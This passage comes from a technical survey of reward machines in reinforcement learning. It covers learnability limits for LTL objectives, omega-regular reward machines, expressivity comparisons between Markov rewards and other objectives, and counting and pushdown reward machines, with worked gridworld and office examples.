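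Yang and colleagues extend the result to every formula that is not finitary by showing that each has a repeating infinite run whose verdict can still flip at any point. For "never break a decoration", nothing ever breaks in such a run. They label the states of the two environments so that staying in g follows this run and one of the exits flips the verdict, which makes learning the formula as hard as learning to reach the goal. They also ran existing algorithms for LTL objectives, including the 2018 method, on such environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of steps needed for a near-optimal policy in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell.

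Alur and colleagues proved independently, in the same year, that no PAC algorithm exists for reaching a goal or avoiding a danger. A designer who knows a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability can still get a guarantee, because the lower bound rules out arbitrarily small p. Another option is to accept whatever error bound the algorithm has reached when its time runs out, even if that error bound is useless.

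Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still converge in the limit, as Le and colleagues were the first to prove for all ω-regular objectives. Their algorithm approaches an optimal policy for the average reward by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average rewards, and starts from Büchi automata.

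*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, October 2026) gives a method, close to ordinary Q-learning, for learning to reach a goal. It drops the discount factor, fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every other terminal state at 0, and starts all other entries at 0. The usual convergence proof relies on discounting, which shrinks errors at every update. The new proof instead uses the expected time until the run ends, which the learner need not know. For the office patrol, with 108 positions and four machine states, the Q-table has 1,728 entries, whereas a full model of the transitions has about 746,000. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version found the optimal value every time and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which learns a model.

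The proof assumes that the run eventually ends whatever the agent does. This assumption fails for a patrolling robot that can stand still. In principle, one can merge each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, but finding those regions requires knowing which transitions are possible.

Practical methods also use ideas from reward machines. The Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* criticises earlier LTL methods for needing too much data and not making clear how to set their key parameters. Its own learner extends Q-learning with "counterfactual imagining", which is similar to the relabelling in CRM.

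### Omega-regular reward machines

An infinite-run condition alone cannot rank policies that satisfy it equally well. Hahn and colleagues (2023) combine such a condition with discounted reward in one machine, the ω-regular reward machine. It is a simple reward machine with a set of accepting transitions. It may allow several next states for the same events, in which case the agent chooses. Among the policies with the highest possible probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, the best is the one with the highest discounted return.

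In the office with the wire, marking the completed lap as accepting makes the robot take the safe route, and the rewards still encourage it to walk quickly. Another office task requires both coffee and mail, and rewards getting the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

There may be no optimal policy. Suppose the agent chooses a or b at each step, gets 1 for a and 0 for b, and must choose b infinitely often. With a discount factor λ = 0.99, choosing a forever returns 100 but violates the condition. Choosing a for 1,000 steps and then b forever satisfies it and returns 99.996, and switching later always returns slightly more. Hahn and colleagues therefore look for policies that satisfy the condition with the highest probability and come arbitrarily close to the best return.

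Their reduction uses two copies of the product MDP and no discounting:

1. The agent starts in the first copy, which pays the machine's rewards.
2. After each step, it stays in the first copy with probability λ and moves to the second for good with probability 1 − λ. The chance of still being in the first copy falls exactly as the discount would, so the expected sum of the rewards there equals the discounted return.
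3. The second copy pays no machine rewards. Each accepting transition leads to the state t with probability 1 − ζ, as in the 2018 construction, and reaching t pays f.

The expected total is close to the discounted return plus f times the probability of success. A large f gives the condition priority over the discounted return. The paper proves that a suitable f exists and that each such f has a range of suitable ζ, but both depend on the transition probabilities.

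In the wire example, the robot is better off avoiding the wire only if f exceeds about 4, or about 170 if the breakdown probability is 1/100. These thresholds are the same as for the penalty, because losing the chance of f is as bad for the robot as a penalty of that size. With the reduction, the designer does not have to find a reward for each task, but still has to choose a large enough f.

After training, the agent follows the first copy's policy for a fixed number of steps and then switches to the second copy's. With λ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, switching after 1,000 steps loses at most 0.004 of the return.

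Hahn and colleagues tested the method with tabular Q-learning on nine small problems. Four of them show the range:

| Problem | States in the product | Episodes | Time | f | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 4 × 4 grid | 64 | 1,000 | 0.3 s | 10 | 0.99 |
| Choice between two regions | 6 | 30,000 | 5 s | 500 | 0.99 |
| Office patrol with the wire | 876 | 350,000 | 165 s | 10 | 0.5 |
| Office, mail before coffee | 1,248 | 200,000 | 77 s | 100 | 0 |

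In all nine problems, the values of the learned policy matched those that a linear program computed from the full model. With ζ = 0, the first accepting transition counts as success. The office problems needed high initial values in the table to make the agent explore far enough. The experiments show that the reduction works with well-chosen parameters, but f and ζ varied from problem to problem, and the paper doesn't compare the reduction with any other learner. In an environment without a known model, nobody could check the result against a linear program.

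*Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, also from 2023, by Hahn and colleagues, lets the agent earn rewards for promises about its future. In one example, a laboratory robot has to keep visiting a clean room and a dirty room forever, and each time it passes through the dirty area, it promises to decontaminate before it enters the clean room again. If it breaks a promise, it loses everything it has earned. The robot also gets a reward each time it visits the dirty room straight from the clean one. Without that reward, it would do best to keep putting off its rounds to avoid the penalty for decontaminating, like the agent that keeps choosing a. Finding near-optimal policies takes exponential time in the worst case, and doubly exponential time if the designer writes the promises in LTL.

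## Reward machines compared with Markov rewards and other kinds of objective

A task may not need memory even if its reward depends on history, because some Markov reward might lead to the same behaviour. Checking whether one exists requires a definition of "task" that doesn't mention rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proposed three such definitions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only by choosing a reward.

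### Three notions of a task

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice lists the policies she would be content with. Every policy on the list must have a higher return than every policy off it. In a stricter version, the policies on the list must also have equal returns.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies, possibly leaving some unranked, and their returns must follow the ranking.
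- **An ordering of runs.** Alice ranks runs of a fixed length. For example, she may want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

The policies are deterministic and see only the environment state, and Alice compares their expected returns from the start state. Abel and colleagues proved that for each of the three notions, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. One example covers all three. It has two states, left and right, each with actions a and b, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. If ab denotes the policy that takes a on the left and b on the right, the acceptable policies are ab and ba, and the unacceptable ones are aa and bb.

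Suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state and that it starts in each state with probability 1/2. At every step it is then on the left with probability 1/2, so a policy that takes x on the left and y on the right has the expected return

V(xy) = [ r(left, x) + r(right, y) ] / (2 · (1 − γ))

Therefore, V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb), whatever the rewards are, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones. An acceptable set is a special case of a policy ordering, so the example applies to policy orderings too. A two-step run that starts on the left returns r(left, x) + γ · r(right, y), and the returns of the four possible runs satisfy the same equation.

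Abel and colleagues also proved that no other discount factor or transition probabilities would make this task expressible. Under a Markov reward, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. Changing ab in one state gives aa or bb, so if ab were not optimal, one of these unacceptable policies would beat it. The same holds for ba. But if ab and ba are both optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so aa and bb are optimal too.

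This property also gives a polynomial-time test, which requires the transition probabilities. A policy's return is a linear function of the rewards, with each state-action pair weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy uses it. To check a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. These comparisons are linear inequalities, so a linear program either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues proved that a version of the problem is NP-hard if the rewards may take only finitely many values.

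They ran this test on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The fraction that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. So inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples, although people rarely choose tasks by drawing policies at random.

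### Always go in the same direction

Abel and colleagues mention a more natural example without working it out. An agent moves on a grid, and its state is its position. It may choose any direction but should always move in that direction. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down".

A Markov reward can easily specify any one of these four policies. A reward of 1 for every step to the right produces "always right". The difficulty is accepting all four but no mixture of them. A step to the right should earn a reward if the agent has been going right, but not if it has been going up. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases.

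To turn this into a proof, suppose that a gust of wind sometimes carries the agent to a random cell, so that every policy visits every cell sooner or later. There are two cases:

1. At least one of the four policies, say "always right", is not optimal. Then changing its action in some single cell gives a better policy. The new policy no longer keeps to one direction, so an unacceptable policy beats an acceptable one.
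2. All four policies are optimal. Then all four actions are optimal in every cell, so any mixture of them, including a zigzag, is optimal too.

A reward machine with six states solves the problem. Its labelling function returns the direction of the chosen action, which the 2022 definition allows because the function takes the whole transition as input.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
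|---|---|---|---|
| Start | any direction d | "going d" | 1 |
| Going d (four states) | d | "going d" | 1 |
| Going d (four states) | any other direction | "has turned" | 0 |
| Has turned | any direction | "has turned" | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, each of the four acceptable policies has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. The wind changes the agent's position but not the directions it chooses, so it doesn't reduce these returns. An agent that first changes direction on its eleventh step gets a return of 6.5. Any other deterministic policy on positions chooses different directions in two cells. The wind may carry the agent to both cells at any time, so the policy's expected return is below 10. The machine therefore meets even the stricter version of the task, which requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns.

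Without wind, the machine doesn't quite succeed, because an agent that starts in the middle of the grid and always goes right never leaves the middle row. A policy that goes right in that row and up everywhere else produces the same run, so it also gets a return of 10. No reward computed from the run can separate the two policies, however much memory it uses. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. This limitation matters only to a designer who cares what the agent would do in states it never visits.

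### Seventeen kinds of objective

Rewards are only one way to write down an objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen kinds of objective, each of which ranks all policies in any finite environment, with ties allowed. One kind can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The paper settles, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first kind can express the second.

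They compare whole orderings, not just the best policies, because learners often fail to find the best policy. An objective that ranks the imperfect policies correctly still points such a learner in the right direction. The kinds that matter most for reward machines are these:

| Objective | What determines a policy's rank |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected return |
| Reward machine | expected return, with rewards from the machine |
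| LTL | probability that the run satisfies one formula |
| Limit-average reward | long-run average of a Markov reward |
| Outer nonlinear reward | a function of the expected return |
| Inner nonlinear reward | the expected value of a function of each run's return |
| Regularised reward | expected return plus a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities |

In this comparison, a reward machine reads transitions directly instead of events, so no task is inexpressible just because the labelling function lacks an event. The designer builds the machine for one environment.

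Reward machines can express every ordering that Markov rewards can, because a machine with one state is a Markov reward. To show that reward machines can express more, Subramani and colleagues use the environment with a left and a right state and the ordering that ranks ab and ba equally, above aa and bb, which it also ranks equally. A machine with three states can express this ordering. It records the last action, if there was one, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the new action is different. With γ = 0.9, ab and ba return 9, while aa and bb return 0.

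LTL can express this ordering with the formula G((a and X b) or (b and X a)), which is true with probability 1 for ab and ba and with probability 0 for aa and bb. An outer nonlinear reward can also express it, without any memory. Subramani and colleagues give a reward of −1 for a on the left and b on the right, and 1 for b on the left and a on the right. They then take the absolute value of the expected return, which is 10 for ab and ba and 0 for aa and bb.

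### Orderings that separate reward machines from the rest

LTL and limit-average rewards can express an objective that reward machines cannot. Suppose an agent in a room can stay or leave at each step, but cannot return once it has left. The designer wants "always stay" to rank above every other policy and all the others to tie, whether they leave with probability 1/2 per step or one in a billion. The LTL formula "never leave" produces this ordering because any policy with a positive chance of leaving at each step eventually leaves. A limit-average reward of 1 per step in the room also produces it, since the average is 1 for an agent that always stays and 0 for all others.

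No reward machine can, because discounting has the same effect here as on "eventually reach the goal" in the last section. As the probability of leaving shrinks to 0, the expected return approaches that of "always stay". So if all policies that might leave had the same return, "always stay" would have that return too.

This argument concerns how the policies below the best one are ranked. A reward of 1 per step in the room also makes "always stay" the best policy. With γ = 0.99, always staying returns 100, while a policy that leaves with probability 1/10,000 per step returns about 99 and one that leaves with probability 1/2 returns about 1. Many designers would prefer this ranking because it distinguishes a tiny risk from a large one.

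Reward machines can express some rankings of policies that a single LTL formula cannot. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the designer ranks "always a" above "always b" above "always c". Each policy produces a single run, on which an LTL formula is either true or false, so one formula can sort the three policies into at most two groups. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for a, b and c rank them correctly without any memory. A list of formulas with a number for each, as in the 1996 work on planning, could also rank the three.

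Reward machines can express some preferences that limit averages cannot. For example, an agent takes an upper or a lower path to a final room, where it stays forever. A reward machine can make the upper path better by rewarding its first step. Rewards on a finite number of steps don't affect a limit average, so under that objective both paths always have the same value. This comparison considers reward machines only with discounting and limit averages only with Markov rewards, so it leaves out reward machines optimised for average reward, which the last section covered.

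**Outer nonlinear rewards can express some objectives that reward machines cannot.** The same agent might have to take the upper path with probability at least 1/2, with all probabilities above that equally good. If only the upper path gives a reward, and that reward is 1, the expected return equals the probability p of taking that path. Applying the function f(p) = 1 if p ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise, then gives the required ordering of policies. A reward machine assigns a return x to the upper path and y to the lower one, so a policy's expected return is px + (1 − p)y. This is a straight line in p, so it cannot be flat above 1/2 but lower below it.

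The last argument applies to any objective that assigns a number to each run and averages over runs, which includes LTL and limit averages as well as reward machines. Inner nonlinear rewards can express exactly these objectives, and so everything that reward machines can. Subramani and colleagues prove this by choosing rewards that give every run a different return, so that a function of the return can assign any number to each run. They note that computers with finite precision could not distinguish returns that are arbitrarily close together. An ordering that an inner nonlinear reward can express in theory may therefore be useless for training.

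Reward machines, LTL, limit averages, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards can each express orderings that none of the other four can. Subramani and colleagues advise choosing an objective to suit the task, but they don't study how hard each kind is to optimise. This omission matters for reward machines because their main practical advantage is that ordinary Q-learning can optimise them on the product MDP.

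### Policies with memory

The policies in these rankings can be stochastic, but they depend only on the environment state. An agent that learns with a reward machine usually also observes the machine state, so the rankings omit many of the policies that matter most for reward machines. In the five-cell corridor, all the deterministic policies in the ranking tie because none delivers the coffee, and the ranking omits the policy the designer wants.

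The restriction also hides differences between kinds of objective. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at each step in an environment with a single state, and a reward machine gives 1 whenever the action differs from the last one. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Expected return from the machine, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the first action, then alternate | 9 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 4.5 |
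| Toss a coin for the first action, then repeat it forever | 0 |

All three policies choose a with probability 1/2 at every step, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected return, but the machine gives them different expected returns. Subramani and colleagues include only the second policy in their rankings, and it has the highest return under the machine of the policies they rank. An agent that observes the machine state would alternate instead and earn twice as much.

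A Markov reward's expected return depends only on the expected discounted number of times a policy makes each transition. Subramani and colleagues prove that, among policies that depend only on the environment state, any two with the same counts also produce the same runs with the same probabilities. Objectives that can order policies in any way based on these counts therefore rank above reward machines in the comparison. The ranking reverses for policies with memory, as the table shows and Subramani and colleagues also point out.

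Their negative results still hold when agents have memory. If an objective cannot produce a particular ordering of the memoryless policies, it cannot produce any ordering of all policies that ranks the memoryless ones that way. The examples that separate reward machines from LTL therefore still work.

### Is LTL more expressive than reward machines?

These examples seem to contradict the 2026 thesis mentioned earlier, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, which ranks reward machines below LTL, but the thesis compares conditions on infinite runs, while Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies. Each condition in the thesis is one that a run either satisfies or doesn't.

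LTL can express some conditions that reward machines cannot capture. A machine captures a condition if it gives the same return to all runs on one side, either those that satisfy the condition or those that violate it, and a different return to every run on the other. A penalty of −1 for the first broken decoration captures "never break a decoration". No machine captures "visit the office infinitely often", a liveness condition like those in the last section. A run that keeps visiting the office and one that stops can agree for any number of steps, and the longer they agree, the closer discounting brings their returns. So if all runs on one side have the same return, the runs on the other side must have it too.

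However, the thesis's ranking is too simple even for conditions. A reward machine can express "the agent's first visit to the office comes after an even number of coffees" by tracking whether the number is odd or even, but no LTL formula can express this condition.

| What is compared | LTL can, reward machines cannot | Reward machines can, LTL cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on infinite runs | visit the office infinitely often | first visit to the office after an even number of coffees |
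| Rankings of policies | "always stay" first, all others tied | "always a", then "always b", then "always c" |

In both comparisons, each can express objectives that the other cannot. The thesis is right about the conditions that make linear temporal logic (LTL) attractive for tasks without an end, but its ranking does not hold for objectives in general.

### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express: trade-offs between several rewards, aversion to risk, and tasks that depend on what the agent could do. Their theorems do not cover reward machines, whose finite memory helps with the three classes to different degrees.

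Their example of risk is a choice between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 11 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the sure 5. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total and maximising its expected value. Suppose the agent has already earned some reward, and there is no discounting:

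| Earned so far | Sure 5 | Gamble on 11 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½ · √11 + ½ · √0 = 1.66 | sure 5 |
| 20 | √25 = 5.00 | ½ · √31 + ½ · √20 = 5.02 | gamble |

For a risk-averse agent, the better choice can depend on how much reward it has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores unless the environment state records it. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put all runs in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root of another's, or to any of the standard risk-averse functions of it.

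The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that cannot happen in a given environment. If the environment is a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way, the state determines the history and a suitable Markov reward exists. Skalse and Abate exclude this case because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in another environment.

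A reward machine can keep the missing record if there are few possible totals. In the example, one bit recording whether the agent has earned 20 is enough. The machine rewards each payment with the resulting increase in the square root of the total. From a total of 0, a payment of 5 gives a reward of 2.24 and a payment of 11 gives 3.32. From 20, the rewards are 0.53 and 1.10. If the agent receives ten such offers in a row, starting from 0, there are 55 possible totals before the last offer, and the machine needs a state for each.

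No finite machine can do this exactly if the number of offers is unlimited. If the run can end after any offer, the rewards must add up to the square root of the total at every point. A payment of 5 must therefore earn a different reward for each earlier total. With discounting, a finite machine can approximate this as closely as the designer likes, as with counting coffees, but more accuracy requires more states.

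### A required coin toss

Some objectives are best met by acting randomly. Suppose a robot has one cup of coffee and two colleagues who want it, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of their expected numbers of cups. Tossing a coin gives each an expected half cup, whereas always choosing the same colleague leaves the other with none. Skalse and Abate include this "max-min" objective among their examples of trade-offs. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on several rewards only if the ordering ranks policies by a weighted sum of their returns under those rewards, and the smaller of two returns is not a weighted sum.

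A reward machine doesn't help here. If it gives a return of x for serving the first colleague and y for serving the second, tossing the coin gives an expected return equal to the average of x and y, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. For any reward machine, the product MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so a coin toss can tie for best but can never be the only best choice.

If the robot brings a cup every day, memory can replace random choice. A reward machine that rewards each delivery to the colleague who did not get the last cup makes the robot alternate, so both colleagues get the same number of cups in the long run. Alternating would not suit a guard whose route must stay unpredictable, because a thief could learn the pattern. Regularised rewards handle that case by adding a bonus for spreading probability over several actions. A reward machine cannot compute this bonus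 from the events of a run.

Whether this counts as a defect depends on a disputed principle. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which a person's preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number. One condition, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with a third gamble in the same proportion. A designer who is indifferent between the two colleagues must then also be indifferent between choosing one of them and tossing the coin. For environments with finitely many possible runs, Subramani and colleagues point out that if no function from runs to numbers can express an ordering of gambles over runs, that ordering breaks independence or a second condition, continuity. They ask whether going beyond such functions gains much.

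Risk aversion does not raise this question. A cautious designer who scores each run by the square root of its total reward still gives each run a single number, and so satisfies all the conditions. The only obstacle is the amount of memory required.

### What the agent could have done

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever returns. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. For example, two buildings could be identical except that the storeroom door locks behind the agent in the first and stays open in the second. If the agent walks into the storeroom and stays there, it breaks the instruction only in the first building. But the history of events is the same in both, so any reward machine gives the same rewards in both, however much memory it has.

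A designer who knows the building can work around this by adding an event for entering a room with no way back and penalizing it. A machine with one state is then enough. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent Markov reward in any given environment, but no single Markov reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They consider the workaround unsatisfactory because the designer would have to list every state from which the start can't be reached, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped in advance.

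LTL has the same limitation because its formulas describe only what happens along a single run. Other logics, such as computation tree logic, can also describe the runs that are possible from each point.

Modal instructions are useful when the designer's model of the environment may be wrong. A robot trained in a simulated office to avoid breaking decorations might learn to pass right beside them. If real floors are more slippery than simulated ones, it will break some decorations. The modal instruction "Never enter a cell from which a decoration is one step away" leaves a margin for such errors. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for some modal tasks, particularly for avoiding unwanted side effects, and sketch a more general approach.

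## Adding counters and stacks

No finite reward machine can check whether an agent has picked up as many coffees as mails. One remedy is to give the finite machine a memory that can grow. The two standard choices in automata theory are a counter, which holds a whole number, and a stack, which holds a list that the machine can read and change only at the top.

### A machine with counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, gave the machine a fixed number k of counters, which start at 0 and never fall below it. Each transition depends on the machine state, the current events and one bit per counter, which records whether that counter is zero. The transition determines the next machine state, the reward and a whole number, possibly negative, to add to each counter:

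δ: U × (2ᴾ ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ

The symbol ε stands for a silent transition, which the machine makes without reading any events. The machine only tests whether a counter is zero, so counter values of 3 and 300 have the same effect on its next move. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which the counters stay at 0.

Their main example is LetterEnv, a gridworld with letters on some of its cells. The A cell turns into a B cell after the agent has visited it N times, and N varies between episodes. The agent has to visit A until B appears, then visit B, and then visit C exactly N times. Two machine states and one counter are enough:

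- In u₀, each A adds 1 to the counter. A B leads to u₁ if the counter is not zero.
- In u₁, each C subtracts 1. Once the counter is zero, an edge that depends only on the counter ends the run with a reward of 1.

For N = 2 the run looks like this, leaving out steps onto empty cells, which change nothing:

| Event | Machine state | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u₀ → u₀ | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| A | u₀ → u₀ | 1 → 2 | 0 |
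| B | u₀ → u₁ | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| C | u₁ → u₁ | 2 → 1 | 0 |
| C | u₁ → u₁ | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| (final edge) | u₁ → end | 0 | 1 |

The same machine works for N = 200, whereas a finite machine needs a separate state for every count it has to remember.

### Why two counters are as powerful as a computer

Bester and colleagues rely on the textbook result that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of what a computer program can do. The construction has three steps.

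1. The tape of a Turing machine is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for the rest. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.
2. A number can stand for a stack. If the symbols are the digits 1 to 9, the stack is a decimal number whose last digit is the top. Adding a 7 on top means multiplying by 10 and adding 7. To multiply, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from the counter and adds 10 to a spare one until the first is empty. Division by 10 removes the top digit in a similar way. Two stacks and a spare take three counters.
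3. A single counter can stand for three counters with values a, b and c by holding 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ. Adding 1 to b means multiplying by 3, and b is zero if the number is not divisible by 3. With a spare counter for the arithmetic, that makes two.

The construction needs an enormous number of silent transitions. If a, b and c are all 10, the combined counter holds 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, and every change to it takes at least that many subtractions. This makes it impractical for writing rewards, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

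Bester and colleagues say their machines can express every task described by an unrestricted grammar, the widest class in Chomsky's hierarchy. But for some languages in that class, no program can always detect in finite time that a sequence lies outside the language. A machine for such a language would sometimes make silent transitions forever, so the agent would never receive a reward for its last step, not even 0.

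### Learning with counters

The states of the product MDP are now triples of environment state, machine state and counter values. To keep the number of states finite, Bester and colleagues limit episodes to H steps, so no counter can exceed H times the largest amount a transition adds. With 100 steps and additions of at most 1, each counter has 101 possible values. In the office, with 108 positions, a machine with two states and one counter gives 21,816 triples. A machine with three states and two counters gives about 3.3 million.

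Their learning algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning, extends CRM by relabeling each transition for every combination of machine state and counter values. The three-state machine with two counters would need 30,603 updates per step, so they suggest looping only over counter values that have already occurred. They prove that the tabular version converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning, by the same argument as for CRM.

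As with CRM, that argument assumes that the environment's next state does not depend on the machine's memory. Their own example may violate this assumption, because the agent sees only its position and the letter there, while the chance that the next visit to A shows a B may depend on how many visits it has already made. An experience relabelled with a different count can then have the wrong next state, although this matters little here because the best action does not depend on the count. The problem is more serious in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), where an agent collects boxes that disappear from their cells once collected. If the agent later walks through an empty cell, nothing happens. Relabelling that step with a machine state in which the box has not yet been collected would teach the agent that entering the cell does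 not collect the box.

Bester and colleagues tested their algorithm on a LetterEnv task with an extra letter: A until B appears, then B, C, and D as many times as A. Over 40 trials, it needed significantly fewer steps than CRM, with or without reward shaping. Part of the gap comes from repeated training, because the counting automaton handled every count N at once, while the baselines had a separate reward machine and policy for each N.

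In their second task, set in the office, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item, and delivers everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. The automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there is. The equivalent reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values, and Bester and colleagues had to write a program to generate it. Their method again learned faster, across five trials. Extra expressive power cannot explain this, because the amount of mail was capped and the reward machine could express the whole task. On a third task, which involved delivering a single item of mail and needed no counting, the two methods performed about equally.

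### Retracing a path with a stack

In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues added a single stack to the reward machine. The stack holds symbols from a finite alphabet Γ. Each transition depends on the machine state, the current events and the top symbol, and determines the next state, the reward and a string of symbols that replaces the top one. An empty string removes the top symbol, and a longer string can add new symbols above it. The machine can also make silent transitions, which read no events, but only where it could not read an event instead, so its next move is always unambiguous.

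Reward machines with one stack express the deterministic context-free languages, such as the language of correctly nested brackets of any depth. A counter is a stack that holds copies of a single symbol above a bottom marker, and testing it for zero means checking whether the marker is on top. One stack can therefore do everything one counter can, but replacing a stack in general takes two counters.

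In their maze task, the agent has to find a treasure and return to the exit by the same path in reverse. A grammar describes the successful runs, with u, d, l and r for the directions, t for the treasure and x for the exit:

`S → P x`
`P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t`

Each rule for P wraps a shorter path in a step out and the opposite step back. The machine adds each direction to the stack while the agent searches. After the treasure, every move must be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. Any other move fails the task. Suppose the treasure is two cells to the right of the exit and one up, and a successful return gives a reward of 1:

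| Move | Other event | Stage after the move | Stack after the move, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | none | searching | right | 0 |
| right | none | searching | right, right | 0 |
| up | treasure | returning | up, right, right | 0 |
| down | none | returning | right, right | 0 |
| left | none | returning | right | 0 |
| left | exit | finished | empty | 1 |

If the agent goes left at the treasure instead of down, its move does not match the top symbol, "up", so the agent fails even if that route is just as short.

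### Policies that see only the top

An agent that sees the whole stack has a table entry for every possible stack. With four directions and paths of up to 10 steps, the number of stacks is

4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4¹⁰ = (4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101.

Varricchione and colleagues also define top-k policies, which can access only the top k symbols of the stack. The machine still stores the whole stack to compute the reward.

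| What the policy sees | Paths of up to 10 steps | Paths of up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | 5 | 5 |
| Top 2 symbols | 21 | 21 |
| Top 3 symbols | 85 | 85 |
| Whole stack | 1,398,101 | about 1.5 trillion |

The 5 is the four directions plus the empty stack. The policy's table has this many entries for each combination of position, machine state and action. In general, if a transition adds at most m symbols and the machine can make at most e silent transitions that add symbols before it has to read an event, an episode of n steps gives stacks of up to n · m · (e + 1) symbols. With two or more symbols in the alphabet, the number of stacks grows exponentially with that length.

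Counters do not avoid this growth. Varricchione and colleagues show this with sequences of 0s and 1s, each followed by a mark and its reverse. Each sequence of n digits requires a different ending, so a counting automaton needs a different combination of machine state and counter values after each one. The number of combinations must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, however many counters the automaton has. The same argument applies to any kind of memory. A top-k policy saves space only because it ignores most of what the machine stores.

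A top-k policy is as good as a full one if, after solving the full product MDP, all states with the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols have the same value and the same optimal actions. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof needs only shared optimal actions. For example, suppose the treasure lies three cells to the right of the exit. One agent goes straight there, while another goes right twice, left once, and right twice more. Both stand at the treasure with "right" on top of the stack. With γ = 0.9, the first agent's state has value 0.81 and the second's has value 0.66, because the second agent has five steps to retrace instead of three. The best action in both states is still to go left.

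Checking the condition by computer requires a model of the environment and a limit on the stack's depth, and the computation covers the same huge table that the top-k policy was meant to avoid. For the maze, a short argument shows that the top symbol is enough. On the way back, the only move that avoids failure is the opposite of the top symbol. While the agent is searching, the shortest route to the treasure also gives the shortest way back, whatever the agent has done so far.

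Varricchione and colleagues built PaintWorld to show that seeing only the top of the stack is not always enough. The stack starts with one to five symbols for paint stains, and the agent requests units of soap to remove them. A request for i units costs i/(i + 1), so one request for five units costs 0.83, while five requests for one unit cost 2.5 in total. The best plan is to request exactly as many units as there are stains, all at once. An agent that sees only the top two symbols cannot distinguish two stains from five. Of five agents that saw between one and five symbols, those that saw more did better, and only the one that saw all five behaved optimally.

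An agent that sees only the top of the stack also loses the guarantee that Q-learning converges. When the machine removes a symbol, the agent cannot predict which symbol will be on top next, so its problem is partially observable and the convergence proof no longer applies. Varricchione and colleagues therefore expect only an agent that sees the whole stack to be guaranteed an optimal policy in the limit.

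### What the agents learned

The agents with less information usually learned more. Varricchione and colleagues used Q-learning to train one agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack and another that saw the whole stack. They compared these with two agents that used a counting automaton, one trained by Q-learning and the other by its counterfactual version. In their variant of LetterEnv, the A cell turns into B with probability 1/2 after each visit. They also tested the agents in mazes of three sizes. In a harder version, the agent had to find a safe place, bring several treasures back there one at a time, and then retrace its path to the exit.

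| Task | Top symbol | Whole stack | Counters, Q-learning | Counters, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterEnv | learned | improved late | improved late | learned, with more variance |
| One treasure, 5 × 5 | learned | learned | learned | failed |
| One treasure, 10 × 10 | learned | failed | failed | failed |
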